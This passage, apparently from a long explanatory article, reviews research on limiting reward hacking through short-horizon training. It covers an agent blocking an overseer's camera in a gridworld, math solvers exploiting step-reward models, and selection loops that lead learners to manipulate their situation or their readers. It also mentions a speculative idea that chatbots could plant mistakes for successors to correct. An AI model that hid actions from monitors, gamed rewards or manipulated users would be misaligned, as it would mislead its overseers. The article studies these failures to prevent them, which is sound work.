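The researchers then weakened the approver by adding random errors to its forecasts, with a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.9. These errors are large, given that a box earns a reward of 1 and a wasted step loses 0.01. In the example above, exact approval scores the intended move only 0.04 higher than blocking the camera. If the errors for the two moves are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the approver ranks the moves the wrong way round about 46% of the time. At 0.9 this rises to 49%, which is close to chance. An agent that relies on such an approver at every step will often wander about without putting a box in. A longer horizon helps because the agent then takes the real reward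 for a box into account.

| Approval | Short horizon | Intermediate horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Intended behaviour | Intended behaviour, giving way to the hack | Hack |
| Noisy | More failures as the noise grows | Intended behaviour, if the horizon is well chosen | Hack |
| None | Failure | Intended behaviour | Hack |

Farquhar and colleagues report that even with a lot of noise, some horizon gives good performance without hacking. So in this gridworld, developers can benefit from allowing a limited amount of outcome pressure.

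A very noisy approver can also lead to more hacking than no approver. With all approval set to zero, the agent hacked less than it did with noise of 0.9, though it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. A likely reason is that a noisy approver sometimes favours blocking the camera by chance. Once the view is blocked, fewer steps of the hack remain, and a moderate horizon may cover them.

A developer also has to choose the horizon, M. Farquhar and colleagues could see which horizons were safe because they could count the boxes in the hole. A developer who saw only the agent's reward would find that it rose from about 0.94 to 1.86 as hacking became the norm, and would probably choose a long horizon. The temptation would be stronger with a weaker approver, since lengthening the horizon is also a legitimate way to improve poor performance. Outcome pressure would then return through the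 developer's choice of M.

### A safe horizon depends on the length of the hack

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the calculations on grids of up to seven by seven squares. Both the intended behaviour and the hack take longer on a larger grid, but the overall pattern stayed the same. They also built a version with four partly see-through boxes, in which the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared.

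This helps developers whose systems can cheat only through long, elaborate plans. But they would have to know how long the shortest workable hack is, and for a real task they usually won't. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate, which would presumably have to shrink as systems became more capable and found shorter hacks.

A hack longer than the horizon can still appear if the agent makes the hack's first moves by chance. This happens easily in the grid because a box moving along the bottom row to the hole also blocks the camera.

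A slightly longer horizon doesn't always bring slightly better results, either. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two paths and then collects three rewards in a fixed order. The rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path.

| Horizon | Upper path | Lower path | Agent's choice | Total reward it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
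| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The agent with a horizon of one step does as well as the agent that sees everything, but only by luck. The researchers still think a longer horizon generally makes an agent more capable and gives it more opportunity to hack. They present this as a rule of thumb, which doesn't guarantee that increasing the horizon from 5 to 6 will have only a small effect.

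### Starting with an agent that already hacks

Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in the grid with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Over ten runs of each method, MONA with exact approval settled on putting in one box, while ordinary training settled on the hack. In an earlier set of three runs of ordinary training, one never learned the hack, so an agent can evidently avoid hacking simply because it doesn't discover how.

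That leaves two possible explanations for MONA's success: it removes the reward for hacking, or it only steers the agent away from discovering the hack. To test between them, the researchers started MONA training from a network that hacked every time. The network stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as an untrained network needed. Three runs gave similar results.

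This is fairly strong evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces. The network kept blocking the camera, and each time it did, it earned a lower score than the alternative would have. The test does not cover the treacherous turn that worries Byrnes, because this network showed its bad behaviour from the start and training could correct it.

### Heath's learned approver

Exact approval is possible in the grid because a computer can calculate what a well-behaved policy would earn from every position. Real overseers can't calculate this exactly. In March 2026, Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tried a learned substitute for exact approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

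Heath trained two simple statistical models on moves sampled from many episodes. Given the current position and move, one estimates the probability that the episode will end in the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it will end in the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so a move with a 60% chance of leading to the intended behaviour and a 10% chance of leading to the hack would score 0.5. In the best run, Heath also adjusted the estimates so they matched observed frequencies more closely.

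| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released with their code, and Heath did not repeat those long runs. The figures for learned approval come from Heath's own experiments.

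The zero in the last column isn't yet evidence of safety. Heath's runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, and 1,536 steps is about 30 full-length episodes. Most settings had a single run, so another random seed could easily change the results. The agent had also barely learned the task. Its average reward by the designers' real standard was −0.363, while an agent that wanders for all 50 steps without putting a box in the hole scores −0.5. An agent that rarely gets one box in will hardly ever get two in. Heath makes the same point and adds that longer training might produce either a competent agent or a hacking one.

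A fairer comparison would be with ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If that also produced no hacking, we could conclude nothing about the learned approver from the result. Farquhar and colleagues' calculations with noisy approval suggest another possible explanation, that the learned approver is inaccurate and a one-step agent fails because it lacks guidance. The natural remedy would be a longer horizon, but that also makes the hack possible. Heath also tried a horizon of four steps and saw no strong return of hacking, but the runs were again very short.

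Even if a long run succeeded, somebody would still have to label which past episodes ended in a hack to train the approver, and MONA is supposed to protect overseers who can't recognize one. Labels based on the camera's view could make things worse, because in a hacked episode the camera may show only the last box going in. The episode would then look like a success, and the approver would learn to favour the moves that led to it.

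### What the exact approver already knew

Exact approval contains a lot of information about outcomes. The researchers obtained it by optimizing the reward they really wanted in the same world, then gave the agent the results of that optimization one move at a time. So the claim that outcome optimization returns through the approver is correct here. Ngo's complaint also applies, because anyone who could write down the right reward could have trained on it directly, without MONA.

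But an overseer could have produced the same approval without knowing the right reward. The well-behaved policy never puts in a second box, and the two rewards differ only when a second box goes in, so the policy earns the same total under either. An overseer who knows that policy can therefore calculate the approval from the flawed reward. The overseer has to know how to do the job properly from any position, including one where a box blocks the camera, but not that an agent might block it on purpose or how large a penalty would stop it.

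The loan replay also based approval on what another policy would earn by finishing the task, but there the frozen model completed the agent's hack. In the grid, the well-behaved policy leaves the second box alone whatever the agent has set up, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a hack. Outcome information in the approval did harm only when the policy it was based on could be led into finishing the hack.

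This protection limits the agent's ability. Farquhar and colleagues show that training on a policy's expected return amounts to one round of improvement on that policy. One round is enough in the gridworld because the well-behaved policy is already the best one the designers could want. An overseer who is bad at the task would give much worse guidance, and a developer who lengthened the horizon to compensate would again have to guess how many steps a hack takes.

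## Mathematics training: step labels computed from final answers

In the camera gridworld, the researchers could calculate the approval for each move because they knew how a well-behaved policy would finish the task from any position. Mathematics allows something similar on a much larger scale. A language model can finish a partial solution several times while software counts how often the final answer is correct. Researchers use that count to score the latest step. They call this method process supervision, a term that earlier meant people reading and judging each line.

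### Human graders who knew the answers

Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. They used the labels to train a *reward model*, a second language model that predicts how a grader would score a step. One of their training methods treated each step as a separate task, so the horizon was one step, as in MONA. The solver wrote 96 candidates for the next line, kept the one with the highest predicted score and continued from there. It then learned to imitate the lines it had kept.

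Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether whole solutions reached the right answer, and used it to choose among complete solutions. The two solvers performed almost equally well. The one trained on step scores got 12.9% of final answers wrong, and 3.8% of its solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for the other. The outcome-trained reward model's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. On easy problems, checking whether the working is right so far is perhaps the simplest way to predict a right answer. They warned that this might not hold for other problems.

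OpenAI tried human step labels on a larger scale and on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a reward model. They tested it on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each problem, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked one. It picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote among the solutions. A smaller experiment trained both kinds of reward model on the same solutions, using the large reward model from the first experiment in place of human graders. The model trained on step labels again did better.

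The model that wrote the solutions never trained on any of these scores. The 78% therefore measures how well a judge trained on step labels chooses between finished solutions. It is only indirect evidence about what a solver would learn from that judge.

Outcomes influenced the project at several points. The graders saw the correct final answer, though not a worked solution. To earn the top label, a step had to be correct and move the solution forward. The researchers mostly sent the graders convincing solutions that ended in a wrong answer, because those exposed the reward model's mistakes. They also judged success by final answers, and OpenAI recommended step labels partly because the labels led to better results on that measure. Lightman and colleagues called this a *negative alignment tax*, meaning that the safer method also performs better. This gives developers a reason to adopt it.

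Even so, the labels were judgements about steps. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, yet the graders marked 73% of the steps as correct, because they approved sound early steps even in solutions that failed.

### Replacing the grader with a completer

Human grading is slow and expensive, especially for advanced problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, removed the graders by redefining what makes a step good. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, a language model called the *completer* starts from the step and finishes the solution several times, usually eight. Software compares each final answer with the known one. The step then receives one of two labels:

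soft label = completions with the right answer ÷ all completions

hard label = 1 if at least one completion has the right answer, otherwise 0

The soft label estimates the same kind of action value as in the shop example, with a right answer worth 1 and a wrong answer worth 0. The frozen-model replay in the loan experiment used the same construction, and a reward hack came back.

This invented example shows how these labels can differ from a grader's. A tank holds 64 litres and contains 16. Someone adds enough water to fill another 3/8 of the tank, and the question is what fraction of the tank is now full. The answer is 5/8.

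| First step | Valid? | Right answers in 8 completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4" | No | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| "Write 3/8 as 24/64 and add it to 16/64" | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |

Crossing out matching digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. It would turn 26/64 into 2/4, for example, but it happens to give the right value for 16/64, which leaves the completer an easy sum. After the valid step, the completer still has to reduce 40/64, and it makes a mistake twice. Training on soft labels would make the solver more likely to cross out digits, and training on hard labels would treat the two steps as equally good. More completions wouldn't correct this, because they would only estimate the completer's chance of success more precisely.

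Hard labels can get worse with more completions. Suppose a flawed step leads to a right answer 20% of the time. With four completions, the chance that at least one succeeds, and the step is labeled correct, is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With eight it is 83%. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on 160 steps. The two agreed 86% of the time with four completions, and less often as the number of completions rose.

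The method still improved results. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, solved 77.9% of a set of grade-school problems before this training, 84.1% after training on the automatic step scores, and 81.8% after training on scores from a reward model for whole solutions. On the MATH benchmark, its accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with the step scores and to 31.3% with the whole-solution scores. Wang and colleagues used PPO, which normally credits a step with later rewards too, so their training differed from the one-step training that the safety argument requires.

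### Better at choosing answers, worse at finding mistakes

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared reward models trained on step labels from three sources: completions, a language model that judged each step directly, and the human graders of Lightman and colleagues. In the first of two tests, each reward model picked the best of eight solutions, and the choice was judged by its final answer. In the second, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The second test's F1 score is high only if a reward model does well both on solutions that contain a mistake and on solutions that don't.

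| Source of the step labels | Right answers when picking from eight | Score for finding the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human graders | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking reverses between the two tests. The differences in the first test are small, and a simple majority vote beat all three, with 66.2%. In the second test the differences are large, and the human labels did best despite having less than a third as much data. A developer who looked only at final answers would have chosen the labels that were worst at identifying bad steps.

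The weakness was greatest on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, where process supervision is supposed to help most. On 259 such solutions to hard problems, a reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the mistake in 1.2% of cases. The one trained on human labels located it in 28.2%, which is still poor.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a grader judges whether a step is right, while completions estimate whether the solution will succeed from there. The two can differ because the model writing the completions can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. They got better labels by keeping only the solutions where the completions and a language-model judge agreed on where the mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on these labels scored 73.5 for finding mistakes and picked right answers 67.6% of the time.

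Zhang and colleagues also noticed what they call a shift from process to outcome in several publicly released reward models. Researchers often score a solution by multiplying its step scores, so the lowest score matters most. In four of the models, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest score on the final step, which usually states the answer. Although these models scored every step, their assessment of a solution therefore depended largely on its answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the common practice of tuning reward models to pick right answers.

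### Progress rewards add up to the outcome

A completer that solves nearly every problem gives nearly every step a high score, including steps that make no progress. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained solvers on success rates from strong completers, and the solvers learned to rephrase the question without ever solving it. A strong completer can succeed just as well after a restatement, so the restatement scored as high as a step that made progress.

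Setlur and colleagues' remedy was to reward *progress*, the change in the estimated chance of success from before a step to after it. A restatement leaves that chance unchanged, so it earns 0. They said the purpose was to "indirectly maximize" the number of right answers. They rejected the usual view that step rewards should measure whether a step is correct, because a solver may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach the answer.

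Suppose a solver starts with an estimated 0.5 chance of success and writes three steps. The estimate rises to 0.75 after the first step, falls to 0.25 after the second, and reaches 1 after the third, which gives the right answer.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress | Progress from this step onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
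| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

The three progress rewards total 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.5, which is the final 1 minus the initial 0.5. This is no accident. If V₀ is the estimate before the first step and V₁, V₂ and so on are the estimates after each step, then the total over T steps is

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀

Each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the total is V_T − V₀ however wrong those estimates are. V_T is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. V₀ depends only on the problem, so the solver can't change it. If the third step had produced a wrong answer, the total would have been 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A right answer therefore earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one, just as under outcome supervision.

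Progress rewards are a case of *potential-based reward shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. They wanted to give a learner more frequent feedback without changing what it should ultimately do. A designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus for moving from s to the next state s′:

bonus = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that these bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. In the mathematics example, γ is 1, the potential is the estimated chance of success, and a finished solution has a potential of 0. The third step then earns 1 for the right answer plus a bonus of 0 − 0.25, which gives the 0.75 in the table.

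A solver trained on the sum of its progress rewards is optimized for the same objective as one trained on final answers. It may learn much faster, because the progress rewards indicate sooner which steps helped. But if a trick can pass the final-answer check, it is rewarded just as much as it would be in training on final answers.

### What changes when each step counts alone

With a horizon of one step, the later entries no longer cancel the earlier ones. In the example, step 2 gets −0.5, so training discourages it. With a full horizon, step 2 also gets credit for the recovery in step 3, so its total is +0.25 and training reinforces it.

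A short horizon also makes the solver's training depend on the completer's abilities. Suppose the solver can start solving an equation with a clever substitution or by multiplying out the brackets. The completer succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts after the substitution and 6 of 8 after multiplying out. One-step training favours multiplying out, because both steps start from the same estimate and multiplying out leads to a higher one. But if the solver would succeed 95% of the time after the substitution and 80% after multiplying out, full-horizon training favours the substitution.

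Using a separate model to complete the solutions can restrain the solver a little, since the solver gains nothing from a first step that only it knows how to use, but the reward still depends on outcomes. If the solver completes its own solutions, that restraint disappears too. Setlur and colleagues point out that rewarding each step by the solver's own progress produces exactly the same update as ordinary training on final answers, because standard algorithms already credit each step with the change it makes to the expected result. A developer could therefore set the horizon to one step, score every step separately and still be doing outcome supervision.

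To gain something from progress rewards, Setlur and colleagues used a different model, called the *prover*, as the completer. They combined its estimates with the outcome reward:

credit for a step = solver's own chance of success after the step + α · progress for the prover

The first term credits every step with the final result, as in ordinary training. The second term scores each step on its own and is weighted by α. If the solver also received credit for the prover's later progress, the cancellation would turn the second term into another copy of the outcome. The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, because if it always fails or always succeeds, no step counts as progress. In experiments with Google's Gemma models, this combination raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points over training on outcomes alone and needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

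### Does a learner need step labels?

A wrong answer at the end of a 20-line solution doesn't show which line was wrong, so researchers had expected learning from outcomes to need far more data than learning from steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that under certain conditions the difference is much smaller than expected.

Their method takes a collection of attempts with only a total reward for each, and looks for step rewards whose sums match those totals. Any algorithm that learns from step rewards can then use them. Suppose a task has two steps. The learner first chooses A or B, both of which lead to the same position, and then chooses C or D. In the data, A followed by C earns 1.0, A followed by D earns 0.6, and B followed by C earns 0.7. Switching from C to D lowers the total by 0.4 and switching from A to B lowers it by 0.3, so B followed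 by D should earn 0.3, even though no attempt in the data used that combination. The data have to include every choice at every step, but not every combination of choices. With two choices at each of 20 steps, that means covering 40 choices rather than about a million combinations.

For any policy, the theorem limits the gap between its true average reward and the average that the reconstructed step rewards predict. Apart from a constant factor, the gap is at most

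H^{3/2} · √(C · log(m/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, m is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage and is large if the policy often takes steps that are rare in the data. "No harder" is used in a technical sense that ignores factors that grow as a power of H. By this formula, doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy.

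The theorem assumes that all the data were collected before learning began, that the total is exactly the sum of the true step rewards, and that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. Coverage is hard to achieve with language models. In the example, A and B led to the same position, so the learner could use the data on C after A to judge C after B. When a model writes text, its position usually includes everything it has written so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same position. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, covering every step is essentially as hard as covering every whole solution. They also leave open the case of a model that keeps generating new attempts as it learns, which is how developers train reasoning models.

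A second theorem, on automatic step labels, shows that if training adds up progress rewards over the whole task, the best policy is the same as under the original outcome reward, whichever completer supplies the estimates. This generalizes the cancellation in the last example. But Jia and colleagues construct a task in which adding up the success estimates themselves leads to a policy that loses at least a third of the maximum reward. This could happen if every restatement of a problem scores 0.9, since ten restatements would earn 9, while a correct three-step solution would earn at most 3.

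Both theorems are about learning the outcome reward well, not about whether it is a good thing to learn. In the shop, the owner might mark down the AI's request for administrator rights because it looks suspicious. The accounting software's profit figure doesn't reflect that judgement, so a learner couldn't reconstruct it from any amount of profit data. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. Jia and colleagues' paper therefore gives people reason to reconsider step labels if they want them to save data, but not if they want them because an overseer may object to a profitable step.

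### Why DeepSeek gave up step-level reward models

Several Math-Shepherd researchers worked at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Just over a year later, DeepSeek trained its best-known reasoning model without such step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose rewards on mathematics, programming and logic problems came from simple rules. Software checked the final answer or ran the program against tests, and the model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

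DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for these problems, both for judging steps and for judging final answers. They had found that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit a learned reward model, and that retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing power and complicates the system. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts two further reasons that DeepSeek's report gave against judging steps: in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

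DeepSeek's concern about exploitation fits what supporters of process supervision already concede, that a solver can learn to make a single step look better than it is. But DeepSeek objected to learned judges of both steps and outcomes, so the concern doesn't show that rewarding outcomes is safer. The researchers trusted rules that check an answer against the correct one, and such rules exist only for some tasks. For general requests they used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

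R1's training also rewarded more than final results. In a later stage, DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, accepting slightly lower performance to make the reasoning easier to read. The reward model for harmlessness scored the reasoning as well as the final reply, while the one for helpfulness scored only the final summary. DeepSeek did not have a judge grade each line of mathematics.

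*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the explanation that models would not learn to correct themselves if step rewards controlled their reasoning too closely. This probably depends on the kind of step reward. In the three-step example, progress rewards discourage the wrong turn but give the recovery the largest reward. A grader who stops at the first mistake, as Uesato and colleagues' graders did, would give the recovery no reward.

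### Step rewards in 2026

The leading American labs publish few details of how they reward their reasoning models, so current practice is clearer from open research, where step rewards mostly supplement a check on the final result. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) presents step rewards as such a supplement, and it describes labeling a step by the share of completions that reach the reference answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) lists Math-Shepherd's soft and hard labels as the two common ways to estimate a step's quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends caution with any step reward, since a solver may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

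Some recent methods do judge the step itself. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models for medical reasoning and scores each step against written criteria, such as faithfulness to the evidence the model has retrieved. It then compares that score with the scores of other steps taken in similar circumstances. This is close to the original idea of process supervision, with an AI judge in place of a person. A step that ignores the evidence can lose reward even if it leads to the right diagnosis.

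Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, ask a general-purpose model one yes-or-no question about each step and use the probability it gives as the step's score. This requires no step labels or completions, and the same model works for household tasks and web shopping. But they add these scores to training that also rewards the final result, so a step can still gain from an outcome that the judge did not predict. This is true of any method that combines step scores with outcome rewards, however carefully the judge assesses the steps. Applying MONA would mean dropping the outcome reward for earlier steps, which would remove much of these researchers' reason for using reinforcement learning.

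Other methods compare steps with a worked solution. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models receive step rewards on grade-school problems when their intermediate calculations match those in a reference solution. This doesn't reward a lucky answer, but it can penalize a valid solution that takes a different route.

*ProcessThinker* (2026) trains models to answer questions about videos. It scores each partial answer by how often the model reaches the correct final answer from that point, and averages these scores over the whole response. Training on this reward alone gave an average of 59.7% on four tests, compared with 57.9% when the researchers added a separate reward for the final answer. They call the better version "process-only", although all its step scores come from checking final answers.

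## Population-based training: selecting among short-sighted learners by their scores

In mathematics training, final answers influenced training through the step scores. Results can also influence a model whose step scores ignore them, if an outer loop keeps the models with the best results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* by putting an automatic outer loop around learners with a one-step horizon and measuring how often the learners gave up reward now to improve their own situation later.

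### How the outer loop works

*Population-based training* trains many learners side by side, usually to find good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, software compares the learners' performance. In the version Krueger and colleagues used, copies of the best 20% then replace the worst 20%, and the software makes small random changes to every learner's settings. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, calls the copying "exploit" and the random changes "explore".

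The outer loop copies a learner's weights as well as its settings, so it can spread the learner's behaviour directly. It also selects many times within a single training run. But it favours whatever scores well at the moment of comparison, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that this greediness can lead to poor performance later in training. The outer loop's horizon is therefore limited too, though it may be longer than the learners'.

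### Playing against one's own last move

In the main test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, but it cannot see what it did the step before.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns ½ more than cooperating, whatever the previous action was, but having cooperated adds 1 to the next reward. A learner with a one-step horizon should therefore never cooperate. Despite the names, the designers want the learner to defect here. Cooperation represents any action that lowers the current reward and changes the learner's later circumstances, as when the shop's AI accepts a low approval score for requesting administrator rights that will later inflate its profits.

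Suppose two learners have each just cooperated. One cooperates for ten more steps and earns 0. The other defects ten times, earning ½ once and −½ nine times, for a total of −4. Every update in the inner loop pushes both learners towards defection, but an outer loop that selects on total reward will keep the cooperator.

In these experiments, population-based training didn't even use the total. It compared only the rewards on the last step of each interval. This can still favour cooperators, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. If a learner cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is

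p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

That gives −0.05 for a learner that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. A single reward already reflects the learner's earlier behaviour, so the outer loop can favour investment without adding up rewards.

The paper's appendix gives an example with five learners that always cooperate, no inner loop and a selection after every step. Learner 1 suddenly switches to defection. Krueger and colleagues follow the next two steps and describe a repeating cycle in which learners 1 and 2 copy each other. By the payoff table, though, the defection should die out:

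| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Change after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 2 |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 3 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 3 |

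Defection spreads only while there is earlier cooperation to exploit. Cooperation persists in a population that the outer loop scores one step at a time.

### What the learners did

The inner loop used REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm, with a discount factor of 0. The learners almost never settled on cooperation without an outer loop, but they often did with population-based training and a large population. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found more cooperation with larger populations and with shorter intervals between rounds of selection. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. A shorter interval means more rounds of selection, and presumably leaves the inner loop less time to train the cooperation away.

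To test whether a longer horizon alone could produce the effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the sum of rewards over each interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. An outer loop can therefore favour investment in at least two ways. It can add up rewards over a longer period, or it can respond to the correlation between a learner's present behaviour and the situation its past behaviour created.

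A second test used prediction instead of a game. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best immediate prediction was 0 for both. But if it predicted more than ½ for the second number, the first number would be 0 on the next step. Predicting just over ½ instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it reduces the total error if the first number would otherwise vary enough. Learners often made this trade when trained with the outer loop, but not under ordinary training.

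Some short-sighted learners also failed the game without any outer loop. These used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, which here means averaging the rewards that followed each action. The learner chose the action with the higher average, except on 10% of steps, when it chose at random. In 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time, and the pattern persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

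The explanation is again a correlation, here between the learner's successive moves. If the learner has mostly been cooperating, about 95% of its cooperative moves follow another cooperative move and earn 0, while the rest follow a defection and earn −1, for an average of −0.05. If it has mostly been defecting, defection averages 0.95 × (−½) + 0.05 × ½ = −0.45. Cooperation therefore looks better. An occasional defection after cooperation earns ½, which can lead the learner to switch, but several defections in a row soon lower defection's average again.

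This happened only when the learner started with cooperation as its previous action and one artificial memory of a defection that earned −½. Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often short-sighted training goes wrong by itself, but it shows that setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

### A recommender that changes its readers

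Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each reader would click, and the site used the network's predictions to choose the top article. Showing an article to one type of reader increased that type's interest in similar articles. Readers who liked the top article became more likely to return.

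The network could therefore become more accurate by learning what readers liked or by changing readers so that they were easier to predict. Its training rewarded only the accuracy of the current prediction, but an outer loop that later compared networks could also reward them for changing readers.

The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 networks each, with and without population-based training. The outer loop selected networks by accuracy every ten steps and did not alter any settings, so it affected training only by copying weights. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps.

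More accurate networks might change their audience more for reasons unrelated to selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at the same level of accuracy. The outer loop produced more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They infer that only fairly strong predictors can benefit from changing their audience.

In the simulation, recommendations change readers by design, and the result depends on details such as the mix of readers changing faster than the readers' interests do. The simulation illustrates how selection can add to a feedback effect, but it doesn't estimate what happens on real news sites.

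### Moving learners out of the situations they create

The paper's proposed remedy is *context swapping*. Each learner starts in a separate copy of the environment and moves to a different copy after every step. In the game, a cooperating learner's reward still falls by ½, but the benefit of 1 now goes to the learner that arrives next. The outer loop then ranks the newcomer higher and the cooperator lower. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

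In both simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level in training without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run.

Swapping networks between copies of the news simulation failed. The copies began with the same readers but grew apart, so a network that moved between them met readers whom other networks had already changed. With population-based training, swapping made no significant difference to how much the readers changed. Without it, swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable when the copies diverge enough to require different behaviour.

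A chain of shops would have the same difficulty. It could move its AIs between branches every week, so that tampering with a branch's accounts wouldn't improve an AI's later record. But repairing a checkout wouldn't improve its later record either, so the owner would have to reward the repair through foresight approval. Each AI would also have to deal with unfamiliar stock and customers. A developer with only one environment, such as a single company's computer network, couldn't use the method at all.

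### Are developers an outer loop of this kind?

A forum post, *ai mistake seeding*, applies the experiment to chatbots and suggests that AI research is itself "a sort of evolutionary outer loop". Suppose the judge of a chatbot's latest reply scores it higher for correcting an earlier mistake. The reward for the correction doesn't reinforce the mistake. But if developers repeatedly train several chatbots on conversations that earlier versions wrote, and discard the lowest scorers each time, they may end up with chatbots that plant easy mistakes for their successors to correct. The post doesn't test this hypothesis, and it argues that companies don't run evolutionary training on language models because it costs too much.

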